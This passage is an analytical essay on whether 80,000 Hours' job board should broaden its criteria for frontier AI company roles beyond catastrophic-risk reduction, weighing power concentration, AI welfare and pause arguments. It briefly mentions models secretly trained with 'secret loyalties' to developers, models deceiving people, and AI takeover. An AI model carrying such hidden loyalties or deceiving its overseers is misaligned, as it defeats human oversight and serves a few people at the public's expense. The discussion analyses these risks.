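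80,000 Hours could run a better test cheaply by showing the same OpenAI vacancy to two random groups of visitors, one with the company note and one without. It could then ask both groups whether they think 80,000 Hours approves of OpenAI and would recommend the job to them. If their answers were similar, a harsher note would probably not help much, and the case for removing the job or showing it only after a click would be stronger.

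## How the aim of a good AI transition changes the criteria

80,000 Hours selects jobs at frontier AI companies mainly for their chance of preventing a catastrophe, but it now describes its aim more broadly. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it wrote that most of the very best ways to have an impact with a career now involve helping the transition to a world with AGI go well. Under this AI transition framing, preventing loss of control is only one part of that goal.

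The transition could go badly even if every AI model did as it was told. A general could use obedient AI systems to overthrow a government, or companies could create software that suffers and run millions of copies of it. Someone who works at Anthropic to prevent these outcomes isn't doing safety work in the usual sense, though the harm could be just as bad. A job board that wants to include this work needs broader criteria, but they could also let in company jobs that prevent no serious harm.

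### What the broader aim includes

The philosopher William MacAskill, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, set out a long list of additions in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). Some people expected effective altruism to fade away as AI safety became a separate field, and others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. MacAskill wanted it to take on the whole transition. He kept the movement's existing causes, including AI safety, and suggested 11 more. These five matter most for jobs at AI companies:

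- **Concentration of power:** a small group could use AI to stage a coup, or to gain control without one and keep it.
- **AI welfare:** AI systems may turn out to have experiences or interests that matter morally.
- **AI character:** someone has to decide how models behave, including whether they simply follow instructions or have good values of their own.
- **Public reasoning:** AI could manipulate people and spread confusion, or help them think and coordinate better.
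- **Gradual disempowerment:** people could lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over work and decisions, without any sudden takeover.

MacAskill thought about 15% of people in effective altruism should work mainly on causes outside the traditional ones, rising to 30% or more. He also thought people who moved into these areas were generally more valuable than additional people in technical safety or safety-related governance. He now works at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI. In March 2026 he published articles there on the importance of AI character and on practical projects to prepare for AGI, according to Forethought's *William MacAskill* page.

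80,000 Hours has broadened its list of problems in a similar way. Its main article on AI risk used to focus on AI systems that seek power for their own ends. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, it added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. One of its worries is "secret loyalties", where a system appears to serve the public but its developers have trained it to advance their own interests. 80,000 Hours thought it might be even more important for people to consider working on power grabs than on AI takeover, because so few people work on power grabs. It also said the problem might turn out to be less pressing than it seemed.

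By April 2026, the menu on the 80,000 Hours site listed extreme power concentration as a "core problem", alongside loss of control. It listed the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment and AI-enhanced decision making among its "emerging priorities".

### How the criteria could loosen

The 80,000 Hours job board ties its listings to a set of "identified key problems", so adding a problem to the set could make more jobs eligible without a change to the rule. 80,000 Hours hasn't said that it applies the rule this way to jobs at AI companies, which it also restricts separately.

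Changing the question reviewers ask would have a much larger effect. If they asked whether a job affects how the AI transition goes, instead of whether it reduces catastrophic risk, almost every job at a frontier company would pass. The people who train the largest models probably affect the transition more than anyone.

Three more jobs help to show the difference. The first is a real post, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Model Welfare*, in a new programme to understand, evaluate and address concerns about the welfare and moral status of AI systems. The other two are invented: a researcher at a frontier company who studies how AI affects jobs and wages, and an engineer there who builds a health assistant for patients.

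| Role | Does it reduce catastrophic risk? | How might it affect the transition? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Misalignment Research | Yes | Shows whether models deceive people |
| Security engineer for model weights | Yes | Decides who can get hold of powerful AI |
| OpenAI, Agent Safety | Probably | Changes how far people can rely on AI agents |
| Anthropic, Model Evaluations | Depends on the tests and who acts on them | Shapes what the company knows about its models |
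| OpenAI, Safety Transparency Editor | Depends on who has the final say | Shapes what governments and the public know |
| OpenAI, Trustworthy AI | Partly | Gives the public a say in a model's values |
| Anthropic, Model Welfare | Mostly no | Could change how people treat AI systems |
| Economic-impact researcher (invented) | Mostly no | Helps governments prepare for job losses |
| Health assistant engineer (invented) | No | Spreads the benefits of AI |
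| Anthropic, Pre-training | No, and may increase it | Determines how powerful the next model is |
| OpenAI, Synthetic RL | No, and may increase it | Teaches models new skills |
| Sales | No, and may increase it | Determines who uses AI and how soon |

The third column has an answer for every job because "affect" covers both good and bad effects. Asking whether a job *helps* the transition is better, but companies say that nearly all their work helps. Anthropic has told applicants for its Pre-training team that they will contribute to "safe, steerable, and trustworthy AI systems". Their duties include research on model architecture, algorithms and optimisers (the methods that adjust a model during training), which is plainly capabilities work.

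Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* describes a job that is more balanced between capabilities and safety. The engineer will lead work on a platform that helps the company "understand, measure, and improve" both in its models. A reviewer using the narrow question has to find out how much of the work concerns dangerous behaviour, but the loose question doesn't require this because measuring either capabilities or safety could affect the transition.

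80,000 Hours uses a stricter version of the broad question to decide which articles and podcasts to produce. It asks how much a piece of work would improve the way AI turns out, and not simply how closely the work relates to AI. The words "how much" and "improve" would rule out many company jobs if 80,000 Hours applied the question to vacancies, but it adopted the question only for its own work.

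A reviewer who took the broader aim seriously would also be more sceptical of some traditional safety roles. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* role is for someone who wants to help "understand and steer" powerful AI systems. Better steering makes an AI takeover less likely, but a model that reliably obeys its controllers would also be useful to someone planning a coup. Security engineers protect models from theft, which also helps a few companies keep sole control of them. These jobs probably still do more good than harm, but a reviewer worried about concentration of power should ask who will steer these systems, which a reviewer interested only in misalignment might never consider.

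### The July 2026 decision

The job board's largest change of 2026 shows no sign that the broader aim loosened its standards. In July, Conor Barnes decided that 80,000 Hours would stop posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. This narrowed the causes the board covered, and Barnes did not announce that it would accept a wider range of company jobs.

His main reason was the speed of AI progress. Models such as GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Mythos, and Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors had improved faster than he expected. He thought a plateau in AI capabilities was now very unlikely, and that transformative AI was quite plausible within five years and quite likely by 2040. He also thought the transition was relatively unlikely to go well by default. He therefore concluded that experienced people would, on average, do significantly more good in AI-related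 jobs.

Barnes kept junior roles in the three areas because some of them teach habits useful in AI work, such as judging probabilities accurately and weighing possible outcomes by how likely they are. He hoped people in these roles would later move into AI, but admitted that the charities weren't hiring them for that reason. To make up for some of the lost listings, he planned to slightly expand the criteria for early-career roles outside AI, which is the only loosening in the announcement. The board made no changes in biosecurity, nuclear security, effective altruism or macrostrategy (research into the big questions about what to prioritise).

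He agreed that it was much easier to make progress on work outside AI, but thought the urgency of AI outweighed this. Some people had told him that fit matters and that not everyone's best job involves AI. He replied that fit for a type of role usually doesn't depend on the cause, since every area needs people in operations, strategy and communications. He also conceded that the whole decision could be wrong.

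The change was unlikely to affect most of the board's users. Since 80,000 Hours shifted its focus in 2025, roughly 88% of them had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI, 4% had clicked on a balance of those and other roles, and 8% had clicked only or mostly on other roles. These figures don't distinguish between kinds of AI job, so someone who looked only at security jobs at OpenAI and someone who looked only at research on digital minds would presumably both belong to the 88%. The 2025 shift may also have raised that share by driving away people who wanted other roles.

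### Broad for nonprofits, narrow for companies

Four months later, 80,000 Hours still hadn't added AI welfare, economic research or beneficial products to the kinds of role it accepts from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, according to its page of organisations from 11 November 2026.

It was much more flexible about nonprofits. On the same page, its "AI safety & policy" category included Forethought, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for human rights and justice under AI. It also included the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on the worst possible outcomes of advanced AI. Journalism and human rights campaigns could plausibly help the transition go well, though they are hard to call AI safety in the narrow sense.

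So 80,000 Hours already seems to define useful AI work broadly, except when it assesses frontier companies. It has good reason to treat them differently, because a badly chosen job at OpenAI could speed up the development of dangerous AI, while the main loss from a useless job at a journalism nonprofit is usually the employee's time. In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours gave working at an AI company as an example of a job where people can accidentally do a lot of harm.

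A note to 80,000 Hours' career review may leave room for broader company roles. In it, 80,000 Hours guesses that some jobs not directly focused on catastrophic risk are often helpful, including "new initiatives aimed at increasing the chance of a beneficial outcome for society". Anthropic's model welfare job could fit that description, and so could a charitable product launch, on a generous reading. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it hasn't written as much about these roles, and the note is advice to individuals, not a rule for deciding which jobs to list.

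There is little evidence that other boards have recently loosened their criteria. AI Safety Careers is permissive, but it describes this as its scope, not as a change made to improve the transition. The *Opportunities Board* labelled an $80,000 research job on how AI models reason about animal welfare as both "AI safety & policy" and "Animal welfare", so readers could see why it was there. The researcher would test ways to reduce models' bias against animals, which is work on AI character.

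Training has changed more visibly. MacAskill was pleased that BlueDot Impact had a course on AGI strategy and had added AI-enabled coups to its reading list, though he wanted the organisation to go much further. A course can teach people about coups without recommending any particular employer, so this doesn't show that BlueDot would approve of more jobs at AI companies.

At 80,000 Hours, falling trust in the frontier companies seems to have influenced the job listings much more than the new list of problems has.

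### The case for counting other harms

The best argument for broader criteria is that solving misalignment wouldn't solve the other problems and could make one of them worse. If a company has secretly trained a model to be loyal to its chief executive, the model is aligned with the chief executive, and a researcher who looks only for models that disobey their developers might find nothing wrong.

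In a comment on MacAskill's essay, one reader used a simple calculation to show why it can be worth working on both kinds of problem:

value of the future = chance of avoiding AI takeover × share of the possible value that people then achieve

Suppose there is a 90% chance of takeover and, if people avoid it, a 90% chance that they waste most of the future's value. If we treat the bad outcomes as worth nothing, the expected value is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1% of the best possible future. Completely solving either problem would raise it to 10%. Halving both risks would raise it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, and would probably be easier than eliminating one of them.

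MacAskill replied with an example that was less favourable to his own position. If the chance of takeover is 90% and the other problems destroy only half of the remaining value, the future is worth 5% of its potential value. Eliminating takeover risk would raise this to 50%, while halving both the takeover risk and the other losses would raise it to only 41%. He still thought a mixture of work was best, because halving two problems is probably easier than completely solving one.

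An individual job makes only a small difference, so comparing small improvements is more useful. In MacAskill's example, reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point adds 0.5 points of value, while reducing the loss from other problems by 1 point adds only 0.1. A job seeker who accepted those numbers would need to be at least five times as effective on the other problems to choose them. If the chance of takeover were only 10%, with everything else the same, a 1-point improvement on the other problems would add 0.9 points, making them the better choice. Two advisers who disagree about the chance of takeover could therefore rank a model welfare job and an alignment job differently, even if they agree about what each employee would achieve.

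Broader criteria also help direct people to neglected work. MacAskill pointed out that technical safety already had fellowships, high status and, at some employers, starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares. Many of his other areas had almost no trained people. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, commented that the funder was open to supporting more of these areas than it received applications for.

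Some of the work also has to happen inside the companies. Outsiders can study how an AI model ought to behave, but employees write its rules and train it to follow them. Researchers on model welfare may need access to a model's internal workings, and economists may need records of how customers use it. If a job board never lists such roles, people who would do them well may not hear of them.

But MacAskill's argument gives job boards little reason to list more company roles in general. He recommended these areas because they were neglected, whereas frontier companies already spend huge sums on products and larger models. By his reasoning, listing the health assistant engineer's job would be a poor use of a board's limited space.

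### The case for a narrow list

The main drawback of a longer list is that it can draw good people away from more urgent work. This matters more for managers and operations staff, who could work on almost any of these problems, than for specialists. A philosopher who studies consciousness, for example, might never have become a security engineer. In a career review of senior management jobs, 80,000 Hours reports that two surveys of AI safety organisations found these roles the hardest to fill. At least one nonprofit planned to grow from about 40 staff to 80 within a year. A manager who left such a group to run an economic research team at OpenAI would be hard to replace.

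80,000 Hours describes the employers in that review broadly, as organisations "working to make AI go well", but it still wants candidates to have deep knowledge of AI safety.

People may also do harm by entering a field too early. One commenter on MacAskill's essay agreed that AI character and digital minds might matter as much as AI safety, but didn't want the typical newcomer to work on them. The commenter thought newcomers could easily push a field in a bad direction, because there were few mentors and few ways to tell whether the work was succeeding. The commenter also thought effective altruists overrated speculative, philosophical topics because they enjoyed them. Another commenter, who worked on some of the topics, would not have wanted to double the number of people in them if all the newcomers leaned towards consequentialism, which judges actions only by their results, because too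 many people with the same outlook could distort the discussion.

MacAskill accepted part of this. There weren't yet enough organisations and fellowships to absorb many people, so he expected most of those interested to follow other careers for now and switch later. The shortage is also a practical problem for job boards, because a board that announced a much broader aim would find most of the vacancies at the frontier companies. On 11 November, Forethought had two open roles, while those companies had hundreds.

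AI companies would benefit from this change, because "making the transition go well" is close to how they describe their own purpose. Remmelt Ellen complained in 2024 that 80,000 Hours called Anthropic "an AI safety and research company" while listing jobs that helped AI companies grow commercially. If a board counted every well-meant product as help with the transition, a company could advertise ordinary commercial jobs to people who came there to reduce the danger from AI. It could also point to its welfare and economics teams as evidence of responsibility without changing what it built.

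A narrower list can still include some work on other concerns. A commenter who worked at Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports people working on existential risk, noted that people were already working on several of MacAskill's areas under the name of AI safety. Lightcone worked on using AI to improve reasoning and coordination, and the commenter did this work to make human survival more likely. Reviewers can accept such roles without broadening their criteria. They would mainly exclude jobs that improve the world only if humanity has already avoided disaster.

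### More problems, less time

Under the broader aim, a job that speeds up AI needs a larger safety benefit to justify it, even though more powerful AI could cure diseases and make people richer. This is because the broader aim gives people more problems to solve before transformative AI arrives. In the formula for differential progress, that raises *r*, the risk that each lost day adds.

Wei Dai, another commenter, thought at least one of the additional problems probably couldn't be solved without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of decades. Deciding how to treat AI systems may require a good theory of consciousness, and defending people against AI persuasion may require a better understanding of philosophy itself. He worried that people who built careers on these problems would become attached to their own solutions and make it harder to agree on a pause. This risk seems greatest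 at an AI company, where an employee's salary and shares may also depend on believing the company's approach is good enough.

MacAskill also wanted to slow the fastest stage of AI progress, but he thought short delays would bring much of the benefit. He suggested that the value of extra time grows at most logarithmically, so each doubling adds the same amount. Extending the critical period from six months to a year would then do as much good as extending it from ten years to twenty, and be far easier to achieve.

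Dai replied that the benefit might instead grow faster as a pause went on, because success could require solving several problems at once. He gave an example in which the chance of solving one problem after *x* years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10). The chance begins at 50% and rises to 75% after ten years and 88% after twenty. If success requires solving four such problems, it begins at 6% and rises to 32% and then 59%. The second decade therefore adds half as much as the first when there is one problem, but slightly more than the first when there are four.

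These curves are only illustrations, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. But extra time is valuable on both men's views, so neither view gives a job board much reason to accept the Pre-training or Synthetic RL roles for the sake of a good transition.

### Keeping a broad criterion strict

A job board could count harms other than misalignment without accepting everything in the table. It could start by asking the reviewer to name a severe harm and explain in a sentence or two how the employee would reduce it. "Looks for hidden instructions that would make a model serve one person" would be specific enough, unlike "Helps AI benefit humanity", because the harm is clear and a reader could check whether the duties match.

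The reviewer should also ask whether the work needs to happen at a frontier company. A welfare researcher may need access to unreleased models, but the health assistant engineer could probably build something similar elsewhere. 80,000 Hours already suggests working for companies that make socially beneficial AI products, including in medicine, but don't help bring about transformative AI. An employee there could help patients without making a frontier company more successful.

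A job board also has less reason to send scarce applicants to work that a company would pay for anyway because it attracts customers. This shouldn't be an absolute rule, or it would exclude many security jobs. But a board should require much stronger evidence to list a product job that offers only a general benefit to society than to list a job that helps prevent a specific disaster.

A board could keep its ban on capabilities roles whatever harms it added to its criteria. Without the ban, an applicant could defend almost any such role by saying that a more careful company needs to win the race, or that a better model will help people reason. These claims may occasionally be true, but a reviewer can't check them in a minute.

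Anthropic's Model Welfare job could pass all of these tests. Companies may mistreat AI systems that matter morally, and the employee would investigate this harm and try to address it. The work has no obvious commercial purpose, though it could improve Anthropic's reputation. An applicant should still ask whether the team has ever changed how the company trains or uses a model.

The economic-impact researcher is a borderline case. Governments would have more time to respond to large job losses if the researcher could publish evidence of them that the company would rather hide. But if managers could block bad news, the job would be closer to public relations. A board could list the role with a note that its value depends on the freedom to publish.

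Reviewers would also have to recheck listings when employers changed the advertisements. 80,000 Hours told Ellen that it had removed a software engineering job on a "Human Data Team" because the job now looked potentially more focused on capabilities than it had in the posting 80,000 Hours first received. Similarly, a job studying how AI affects workers could become one helping customers automate their work, while keeping the same title.
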